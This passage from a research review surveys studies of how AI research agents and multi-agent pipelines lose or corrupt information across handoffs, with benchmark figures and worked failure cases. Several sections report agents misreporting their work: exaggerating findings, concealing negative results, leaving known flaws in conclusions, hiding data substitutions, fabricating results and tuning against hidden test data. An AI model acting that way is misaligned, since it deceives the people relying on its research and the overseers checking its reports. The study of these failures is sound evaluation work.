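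Repeated summarising makes these losses worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how well agents pass on rules they have worked out for themselves. All six models, from two providers, lost performance at handoffs. Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one, which many agent systems do by folding new events into a running summary. This loss disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record. Wang and colleagues found something similar over three handoffs. When later agents could recall only part of the earlier material, the survival score for remarks fell by a further 0.38 for one model and 0.28 for another. When they could read all of it, the decline was too small to distinguish from zero.

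### DELEGATE-52: files that should arrive intact

Summaries have to leave things out, but a data file should pass from one stage to the next intact. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests whether it does. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of working documents from 52 professional domains, including crystallography, accounting and music notation. Each set has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 5 to 10 possible edits, and some related files that the edits do not need.

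Each edit is paired with another that reverses it. For a charity's accounts, the model must split the ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers did not have to write correct answers by hand. They chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 interactions, each in a new session where the model saw only the files and one instruction. This is close to a chain of 20 handoffs with nobody checking the files in between.

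The researchers wrote a program for each domain that scores how closely the restored document's content matches the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it. They tested 19 models, five of which appear below.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one critical failure |
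|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |

The three best models corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would have missed the difference. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, passed in 11 of the 52 domains.

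Average scores decline smoothly, but in individual runs the models restored the document almost perfectly on some round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues count any loss of at least 10 points in a round trip as a critical failure, and these failures explain about 80% of the total damage. Stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but their critical failures came later and less often. Someone who checked only one handoff would probably find the document nearly intact.

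When weaker models damaged content, they mostly deleted it, while the strongest models mostly altered it. Alterations are worse for a pipeline, because a program can easily count missing rows but may have no way to detect a changed value.

Scores fell more slowly than the product rule would predict. If every round trip had preserved the same share of the score as the first, GPT-5.4 would have ended at 56 instead of 71.5, and Gemini at 72 instead of 80.9. As with METR's falling hazard rates, the reason may be that the sample mixed fragile documents, which broke early, with sturdier ones. Damage continued in a longer chain of 100 interactions, where GPT-5.4 scored 58.7.

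Four GPT models lost another 6 points on average when given tools to read and write files and run code, and GPT-5.4 lost 3. The tools added a lot of text to read, and the models often rewrote files by hand instead of using code to make precise changes. GPT-5.4 also did much worse on larger documents, finishing at 91.4 on those of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of 10,000. Removing the distractor files raised its score by only 0.4 points after one round trip, but raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

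The benchmark is a limited model of research. It covers only reversible edits, and a low score does not show which half of a round trip went wrong. It may also overstate the models' reliability, since they carried out about one instruction in six only partially, and a partial edit is easier to undo. On the other hand, many research stages only need to read a dataset. If ordinary software copies the file and the model never rewrites it, most of this damage cannot occur.

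A later note by the same researchers, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems with verification loops and specialised tools may do better than the paper's simple setup. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of how much better. The Python result doesn't show that verification helps, because the models in the main experiment could not run the code to check it, and they may just have had more training on code. Scores on the benchmark have also risen quickly, from 14.7 for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 sixteen months later, so newer models probably score higher still.

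### Kosmos: joining two fairly reliable streams

Many research conclusions combine results from different stages, such as a pattern in the data and a mechanism from the literature, so passing files on intact is not enough to support them. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the few figures that separate the individual results from the conclusions that combine them.

Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. It runs many copies of a data-analysis agent and a literature-search agent, which share findings through a store the developers call a structured world model. After each round, Kosmos adds summaries of the new results to this store and uses it to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites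 an analysis or a publication.

Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by doing their own analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers behind each statement. They supported 79.4% of the statements overall.

| Type of statement | Share supported | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

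Compounding errors alone could explain much of the drop, even if synthesis is not unusually hard. If a synthesis needs one result from each stream, and errors in the two streams are independent, both results will be correct about 70% of the time. If the reasoning that joins them is sound 82% of the time, the synthesis will be correct about 58% of the time.

Nineteen statements are too few to establish that. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 77%, which includes the 70% expected from two good inputs and flawless reasoning. The gap between synthesis and the other statements is harder to attribute to chance, since 70 of the 83 other statements held up. But statements from the same report can share a mistake, and three reports that the developers chose as representative are weak evidence of how Kosmos performs in other fields.

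In one of Kosmos's successful runs, the synthesis went further than its inputs supported. Kosmos was studying why cooling protects the brains of mice, and found that certain molecules had increased. To rule out the possibility that cells were making them from scratch, it looked for correlations with the raw materials, found no strong ones, and dismissed the idea. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data recorded only the amounts present, whereas the question was about rates of production. The conclusion therefore would not follow even if the correlations were correct.

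*ToMAS* (2026) observes more generally that agents often fail to combine information spread among them even when they exchange messages successfully. Traceability does not prevent this. Every Kosmos statement had a citation, including the one-fifth that the scientists rejected. The citations do make it easier to trace an error to its source.

### How many failures come from coordination?

The best-known attempt to count such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven frameworks that divide work among several agents. The models used date from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The final version covers 1,642 runs and sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result.

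Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the failures. An earlier version gave 36.94%, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats. Neither figure is quite the share lost at handoffs, because both include cases where an agent's action contradicts its own stated reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points to these cases, and excluding them leaves about 19%. Drifting from the task accounts for 7.4 points, failing to ask for clarification for 6.8, and withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together for only 2.7.

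These percentages also do not measure the risk of a single handoff, because the labels apply to whole runs and some runs contain many handoffs. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) counted the handoffs in the same data to convert the percentages to a rate per handoff. Its estimates imply that about 6% of briefs from one agent to another go off target. If those failures are independent, as the paper assumes, ten briefs in a row would all succeed a little over half the time.

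In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) extracted 1,196 failures from public software projects on GitHub. By their mapping, 63% belonged to types that the 2025 taxonomy does not cover. Many of these involved tools, outside services or infrastructure. Coordination may still be as large a problem as it seemed, because people report the failures they notice, and a broken connection will appear on GitHub more reliably than a caveat lost between two agents. Li and colleagues warn that their counts may reflect how visible each type of failure is rather than how common it is.

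*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 debates in which groups of agents reached a wrong answer with 500 that ended correctly. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, but coordination errors appeared in 53% of the failed debates and 14% of the successful ones. A wrong framing persisted throughout 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Failures to recover appeared in 94% and 37%, though part of that gap exists because a debate that ends with a wrong answer counts by definition as not having recovered. Agents in a debate also have the advantage of seeing each other's answers several times, whereas a pipeline stage may see the previous stage's output only once.

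### Free text and typed handoffs

An obvious remedy is to replace prose with a typed handoff, in which software rejects any message that does not fit a schema. A schema is a fixed list of named fields with rules for what each may contain. For the enzyme, it could require a number, a unit from an approved list, the measurement the number came from and the number of runs, so the message "maximum temperature: 52" would be rejected.

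Schemas are good at catching missing fields, text in place of numbers, unknown sample names and impossible values. A range check would have stopped the droplet agent's recipe with 60% ethanol, which the platform could not mix, and a schema in the GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory screened out experiments that its robots could not perform. But most silent errors are values that a schema allows. A range check would have accepted the 180° that the droplet program recorded for failed measurements, because 180° is a valid contact angle. A schema would also accept a plausible number with the wrong approved unit, or one real sample's name in place of another's.

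Wang and colleagues also tested a typed format with separate fields for facts and for remarks about their use, though the model still determined what went in the fields. The format was not reliably better than free text. On the remarks, GPT-5-mini scored 0.94 with it and 0.98 without it, while DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 0.83 with it and 0.78 without it.

The content of the fields made far more difference. In another test, each fact came with a list of the people who could see it. With correct lists, neither model revealed anything private in 48 trials. When the researchers reversed the lists, one model revealed private facts in 44 trials and the other in 38, about as often as with no restriction. Precise wording helped even without a schema. GPT-5-mini revealed private facts in 35 of 48 trials when told to "use discretion", and in 2 of 48 when told outright that the fact was confidential. "Leave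 sample 7 out of the average" may likewise survive a handoff where "treat sample 7 with caution" would not, though none of these studies tested scientific caveats that way.

Machine-checkable fields make checking more effective. In a test in *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model caught 59.0%. The remaining risk came from requirements that the first agent had extracted wrongly. Cemri and colleagues had also concluded that standard message formats would not be enough by themselves.

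Strict formats also introduce failures. *MASLab* (2025) tested one multi-agent system running on a small model from 2024, and traced more than half of its failures on two of three test sets to badly formatted responses. A pipeline can detect these failures and retry. A required field can cause an error that is harder to detect. An agent that must supply a maximum temperature, but has found only the temperature at which half the activity disappears, may enter that number because the field can't be left blank. A field that accepts "not known" gives the agent an alternative, and a link to the original record lets the next stage check what the paper measured.

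## How unchecked intermediate results reach the conclusions

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to measure the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts. The agent compared Aurora, an AI forecasting model, with HRES, a conventional model, by calculating each model's root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Points near the poles get less weight in this average because points on a latitude-longitude grid are closer together there.

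The data covered 727 times, 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. The agent's first attempt crashed because it matched the latitude weights to the wrong dimension. The agent corrected the weights, but another part of the formula still divided by 121 instead of 240. This made the average squared error 240/121 times too large, and its square root about 1.41 times too large. The agent reported an error of 37.9 metres for Aurora's forecasts of the height of an atmospheric pressure level, when the correct figure was about 26.9.

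Nothing else in the run exposed the mistake. The same factor inflated the errors of both models, so it cancelled out of every ratio and percentage, and Aurora still beat HRES. The agent reviewed its own work, found the results consistent and raised no objection. A partial repair had replaced the original crash with an error that gave no warning. A simple test would have caught it, because a forecast that misses by exactly one metre everywhere should have a root-mean-square error of one metre, and this code would have returned 1.41.

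The mistake would not have mattered to someone who only wanted to know which model was better, but the task asked for the size of the error, and the agent got that number wrong.

### Eight hundred research runs

This run comes from AutoResearchEval, which Fei and colleagues released in August 2026. They built its 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes what researchers believed before the paper and what remained unexplained, but leaves out the paper's findings. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other thirty have a numerical target, such as the best published score.

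Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task once, without human help and with a four-hour time limit. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5-mini. The average run took 92 steps. Each run was supposed to cover a whole research project, from ideas and literature through code, analysis and writing to a final review in which the agent criticised its own report.

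Experts read complete runs, wrote down the failures they saw and sorted them into 45 patterns. A judge agent based on Claude Opus 5 then examined the logs, code, data and reports from all 800 runs, and it could rerun calculations. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the experts had marked about 85% of the patterns the judge marked, and the judge found about 81% of the patterns they had marked. The same model found 64% when it read only the transcript in a single call.

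| Failure pattern | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in self-review but reported the conclusion unrevised | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated the findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that the method did not support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that the code did not implement | 72.1% |
| Validated a result in a circular way or through a shortcut | 69.0% |
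| Chose a measure that did not fit the research question | 68.1% |
| Let a small early error cascade through later stages | 23.8% |

The judge marked about 16 different patterns in the average run. Engineering faults, such as unstable calculations and broken output files, made up 7.9% of the total, partly because only seven of the 45 patterns belong to this group. About a quarter of runs had an execution fault, but most of the problems came from work that ran and produced a readable report.

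The cascading pattern appeared in 190 runs, and the judge marked another 134 as partial cases. These counts probably understate how often intermediate mistakes reached the conclusions, because Fei and colleagues define the pattern narrowly, as a minor early error that compounds into total failure. Several other patterns also involve errors that spread. For example, if an agent chooses the wrong measure while planning, the experiment, analysis and report are all based on that measure.

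One agent simulated the level of zinc inside cells. It had looked up the normal concentration, 10 to 100 picomolar, but never compared it with the 0.46 picomolar in its simulated healthy cells. It then claimed that zinc rose 640-fold or even 1,300-fold in cancer cells. With a baseline in the normal range, the increase would have been roughly 6- to 60-fold.

Another agent modelled whether a battery's voltage can reveal wear in its negative electrode. A tenfold unit error made the modelled signal so faint that wear would be detectable only once the electrode was 122% degraded. Degradation cannot exceed 100%, and a published study had already detected this kind of wear. The agent still attributed its result to the physics of graphite and called it a critical finding.

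In both cases the agent already had the information it needed to doubt the number. Fei and colleagues think this is typical, and that the files the agent had produced or collected already contained the evidence to expose most of the failures. If so, the agent could have caught many of these errors without being a better scientist, by comparing two numbers it already had.

The figures are better evidence of which failures are common than of their exact rates, though, because the judge had to meet quotas. Its instructions asked for 25 to 40 separate issues in most runs, with a minimum for each stage of the research, and software rejected analyses that fell short. The next attempt had to contain at least five more issues than the rejected one. Quotas may well make a judge read more carefully, and a later step could drop issues that fitted none of the 45 patterns, but quotas also make it hard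 for any run to be judged free of issues.

### Self-review without consequences

In a task about heating and cooling, an agent tested whether a simple model could forecast energy demand as well as a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical.

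The agent wrote in its review that the comparison relied on a baseline that was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% in the abstract. Retraining the network and adding the even simpler baseline it had called for in the review would each have been a small job.

This pattern was the most common in the collection, occurring in 660 runs. The self-review did not stop a run when it found a flaw, so better detection would not have helped in these cases. It would have helped elsewhere, because the review missed a critical flaw in 62.8% of runs.

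Scores based on the final answer can miss the problem. In a chemistry run, Claude Opus 4.8 calculated that one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule had a clear energy advantage, and supported this with a control case in which the advantage was exactly zero. According to its review, the control could only give zero because the simulation had used identical arrangements for both forms, and individual energies scattered by about 9 kilocalories per mole, compared with a claimed difference of 2. The conclusion still described the difference as robust and received a perfect score.

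Fei and colleagues attribute all this to the agents writing down the flaws they discover and carrying on without repairing them. In their view, a scientist would have to repair such a flaw before publishing. They attribute the problem to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations.

The experiment cannot really separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because six of the eight models ran in the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one. The agents' instructions may also have contributed. The review step told the agent to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer, name the single weakest point and say what evidence would change the verdict, but not to repair anything. The template for the conclusion asked for honest hedging if the evidence was weak, but the agent also had to save a preliminary conclusion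 as soon as it had a first result. An agent could follow the review instructions exactly and still produce what the judge counted as a failure.

The evidence is therefore solid that self-review does not force the agent to correct its report in this setup, but the cause is unknown. Fei and colleagues did not test a harness that blocks the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They expect such a gate could work when the agent has written down the flaw. It would not help an agent that never considered a second hypothesis, because the record would contain nothing to compare with the first.

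Stronger models may solve part of the problem. The judge found invented results in 3% of runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36% for Qwen3.7-Max. But for every model, 72% to 81% of runs contained conclusions that the method did not support, and Opus 4.8 was near the top of that range. All eight models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

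An agent can have a low rate of ignored flaws because it fails to notice them in the first place. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 60%, but the judge called its self-review superficial in 54% of runs, three times as often as for Opus 4.8. Fei and colleagues treat this group of patterns as less certain than those the judge could check against a file, because identifying them depends on judging the agent's reasoning.

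### Choices that never reach the paper

In the energy example, a patient reader could have found the retraction in the review section, but other choices leave no trace in the report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such choices in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. They invented a task that no model could have memorised, in which a method must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. They then gave the systems four opportunities to make a result look better than it was.

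One opportunity was the choice of benchmarks, where each system had to select four of 20 datasets with meaningless names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty when it was given only the names. When it was also given the best existing score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

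Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage, in which a method has access to the test answers in advance, by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest leakage. They found no leakage of this kind, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. It had tested its methods on a smaller sample or on data it had made up, instead of the full data supplied to it, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

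This is a handoff failure as well as a bad choice. According to the logs, one substitution was made to speed up training, which could be a sensible shortcut while testing code. It became misleading because the result was passed to the writing stage without a note that it came from different data.

To test for metric misuse, the researchers let the systems report either or both of two equally valid accuracy measures and added noise that made one look better. Neither system consistently chose the better-looking one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions. When one measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the other was first, it reported both in 17 of 20. It chose while planning and kept to that choice for the rest of the run. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither requested measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used alternatives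 such as its training loss.

The clearest failure was selective reporting. Researchers normally choose between methods by their scores on validation data and save the test data for a single final measurement. If they choose by test score instead, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and their test errors are independent. The best of the five scores will be, on average, about 1.7 points too high with 1,000 test examples and about 5 points too high with 100.

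Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five completed experiments and recorded which one it selected as best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and repeated the test. The AI Scientist v2 selected the experiment with the best training and validation results 82.0% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it. Its rate of selecting the one with the worst training and validation results rose from zero to 49.0%. For Agent Laboratory, the rate fell from 78.5% to 43.5% for the experiment with the best training and validation results and rose from 1.0% to 10.0% for the one with the worst.

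Once a system uses test scores to choose a method, the chosen method's score is no longer an independent measurement, and readers need to know how many candidates that method beat. This applies even when it is reasonable to distrust a method because its test score contradicts its validation score. A newer agent in AutoResearchEval went further, sending 128 submissions to the scoring service and keeping the settings that did best on the hidden test data.

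To test whether an auditor could catch these problems afterwards, Luo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for each of the four faults in 200 projects, half of which contained it.

| What the auditor received | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

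Given only the paper, the auditor was about as accurate as a coin toss. Adding the logs and code improved its accuracy on all four faults, most of all on data leakage, where it rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. The systems had not leaked data themselves, so the researchers planted the leakage by editing the code and logs, which may have made it easier to detect than real leakage.

The false alarms would also be a serious problem in practice. Half the projects in this test were faulty. If only one in ten were, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's alarms would be correct at these error rates. The auditor was a small model from 2025, and newer ones presumably do better. But the difference between the two rows comes from the information the auditor had, not the model, so a stronger auditor would probably benefit from the logs too.

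### Where the first mistake happens

To repair a run known to contain a fault, someone has to find where the fault began and discard or redo whatever depends on it.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs in which agents searched the web to answer difficult questions. They divided each run into segments with a single purpose, such as a search, a check or a decision. Language models proposed which segments contained errors, and human experts checked the proposals. A segment counted as an error only if the agent committed to a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected the route to the answer, or built on such a claim. Failed searches and tentative guesses did not count.

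One question described a snooker match through a long list of conditions. In the first segment of its run, the agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final without checking all of them. One condition concerned when the losing player had turned professional, but in the third segment the agent looked up the date for Zhao Xintong, who had won. By the seventh segment it was treating that condition as met, and it finished in the eighth without abandoning the match. When other models audited the run, most of those without a special auditing method flagged mainly the seventh segment, where the contradiction is plain, and missed the earlier decision that led to it.

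Errors appeared in 97.3% of the failed runs but also in 36.9% of the successful ones, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps behind it were sound. Errors were most frequent where agents made decisions (60.5% of those segments) or wrote final answers (51.8%), and rare in searches (2.9%). Part of that contrast follows from how errors are defined, since a search seldom commits the agent to anything. The contrast still suggests that the best time to check a finding is when the agent starts to treat it as settled.

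In failed runs, first errors were especially common near the beginning and near the end. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them answering general research questions. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

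These positions depend on how the start of a failure is defined. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) both use the earliest step that led to the wrong outcome. People had previously labeled 88 of the 95 runs using a slightly different definition, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of those 88 runs, the study's own label, which came from Claude, was earlier than the human label.

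In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. This pattern resembles the ignored self-reviews in AutoResearchEval, but the figures are weaker evidence because the sample contained only failed runs. If an agent had used the evidence to correct itself, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

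Wang, Wen and colleagues obtained one result that did not depend on anyone's judgement, by searching the raw logs of 58 failed runs of a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of the runs, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. As when the droplet program recorded 180° for failed measurements, software had replaced a missing result with something that looked like a real one.

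*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the selection problem by including successful runs. Human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis tasks. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed anything wrong.

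Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment revealed them. Agents operating computers were more likely to notice a mistake but had less feedback to help them correct it, so they stayed stuck. Data analysis often gives little warning of a mistake, since a wrong average looks much like a right one. Only 102 of the runs were scientific, so the study provides weaker evidence about research than about programming.

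The most common mistakes were invalid actions, but most of these resulted from earlier problems. Failures mostly began with errors in reasoning and planning. A step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be incorrect after an incorrect step as after a correct one. Some of that difference may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, so the ratio alone does not show that one error caused the next. The same mixing makes the falling hazard rates in METR's data harder to interpret.

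Finding the first error automatically is hard. Rahman and colleagues tested six large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the best found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model they trained for this task outperformed all six. In a test that Wang, Feng and colleagues built from their web-research runs, GPT-5.4 found the first error 14.9% of the time. This rose to 20.8% with a method that lists the agent's claims, checks the support for each claim and traces which later steps rely on it.

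*TrajAudit* (2026) reports that its tool for diagnosing coding agents located 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. An error in the middle follows a stretch of correct work, so the tool can detect a change. When an agent misunderstands the problem at the start, everything afterwards is consistent with the misunderstanding, and the tool tended to pick a later step where the effects became visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that about half of faults begin in that first fifth.

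## Complete research runs compared with the skills they are built from

The most direct way to find out whether reliable steps make a reliable pipeline is to test one system twice. The first test measures how reliably it searches the literature, designs experiments, writes code and interprets results when each task starts from a correct input. The second counts how many whole projects the same system brings to a correct conclusion. Most studies run only one of these tests, and they use different models and standards, so the gap between the reliability of steps and of whole projects mostly has to be inferred. Kosmos is a partial exception, because its developers reported separate figures for individual findings and for conclusions that combine them.

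Researchers also disagree about what makes a run successful. Some count a run as successful if its paper passes peer review, others if its conclusion matches a published finding, and others if it achieves a higher score on a benchmark. Only the comparison with a published finding comes close to measuring pipeline reliability, and it assumes the finding is true.

### Papers that passed review, and who selected them

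In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a pipeline of six Gemini 2.5 Pro agents that passed files to one another. The agents generated an idea, turned it into hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the results, decided on revisions and outlined a paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. These models all date from 2025.

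The pipeline started from more than 135 machine-learning papers, and four of its ideas went on to experiments. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

Trehan and Chopra sent the three failed ideas to researchers whose papers the ideas drew on. These researchers mostly thought the ideas were worth exploring but warned about technical difficulties. The ideas failed when the agents tried to turn them into experiments.

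The first attempt failed during coding. The agent kept reverting to an outdated library despite instructions to use another, and it simplified a complex design to fit it into a single file. In the second, training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the planned method with a simpler, standard one. The test was also too easy to separate the new method from the baseline, since both avoided almost every catastrophe in the simulated environment.

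In the third attempt, the plan assumed a fixed set of training data, although the algorithm under study has to collect its own data as it learns. Claude Code then rewrote that algorithm in another programming framework and fed it zeros in place of the real rewards. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made comparisons with it meaningless. The evaluating agent noticed that neither the second nor the third experiment had properly tested its hypothesis.

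The fourth idea was to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into breaking its safety rules. The method was to check how much the model's answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. This did not work, so the revision agent proposed studying why, and that study became the paper.

Trehan and Chopra chose this project because it avoided the difficulties of the earlier ones. It mainly required data analysis, and they put feasibility ahead of novelty. They had also improved the pipeline by then, for example by planning several hypotheses instead of one. One success in four attempts should not be read as the pipeline's success rate, because the last attempt used both an easier project and a better system.

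Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failures across the four attempts. The agents fell back on outdated habits from their training data, simplified the method when the code became difficult, forgot earlier decisions, announced success too readily, lacked practical knowledge of the field, and designed experiments that could not answer the question. Trehan and Chopra trace some of the premature announcements to a handoff in which the evaluating agent relied on reports from the execution stage instead of the raw logs. Even in the successful run, a person had to catch degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results.

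The AI Scientist, one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues audited for selective reporting, has the best-known success. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, submitted three papers generated by the system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the main conference accepted 32%. The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

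Nobody edited these papers, but researchers kept only the most promising outputs at each stage. According to Trehan and Chopra, the researchers picked three ideas out of 40. One criterion for keeping an output was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, a check that would have stopped Trehan and Chopra's second attempt.

Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. This is a good answer to the suspicion that people improved the papers, but it does not help to estimate reliability, because a user of the unfiltered system would receive all the other papers too. One acceptance is 33% of three submissions but 2.5% of 40 ideas, and nobody knows how the discarded ideas would have done. The published system uses o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models from 2024 and 2025, but the submitted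 papers came from models no newer than April 2025, when the workshop took place.

Peer review is also a weak test of whether a conclusion is true. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the NeurIPS conference once sent the same papers to two committees, and the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers also may not see the experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark whose developers found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of their coding-agent tasks. It warns that a paper can read as sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described.

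### Where complete runs break

Benchmarks based on published research avoid this problem by comparing an agent's conclusion with a known finding. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research question, datasets and evaluation criteria from each of 30 papers about the behaviour of language models, but withheld the experimental design and the conclusion. It then split the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that were correct with the share of published claims that it recovered, and a perfect match scores 100.

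Wang and colleagues ran four agents three times on every task, mostly in August 2025. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 46.7, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 41.9 with GPT-5. OpenHands, an open-source agent, averaged 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini.

Scores depended heavily on how obvious the right experiment was. On a task about how well models use information at different positions in a long text, the best agent scored 91.7. On a task about whether race affects a model's medical predictions, no agent averaged more than 34.2, and two scored zero. The original researchers had removed every indication of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues, so they could not isolate the label's effect even if their code ran well.

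Results also varied between runs of the same task. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and one zero would give. The agent evidently had the skills the task required but still failed completely in one run out of three.

Wang and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the error first arose. Most errors arose in planning and drawing conclusions, and fewer in writing and running the code. These counts help in deciding what to fix, but they do not measure the step reliability of each stage. A run that goes wrong in planning does not show whether its later stages would have worked with a sound plan, so the counts probably understate faults in the later stages. Running the same tasks with the original design supplied would show how much planning lowers performance, but FIRE-Bench ran them only without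 it.

The pattern may also depend on the tasks, which needed little computing. On ten further tasks from other areas of machine learning, all three agents tested averaged below 25. On the more computationally demanding of these, the main source of failure shifted from planning to implementation and execution.

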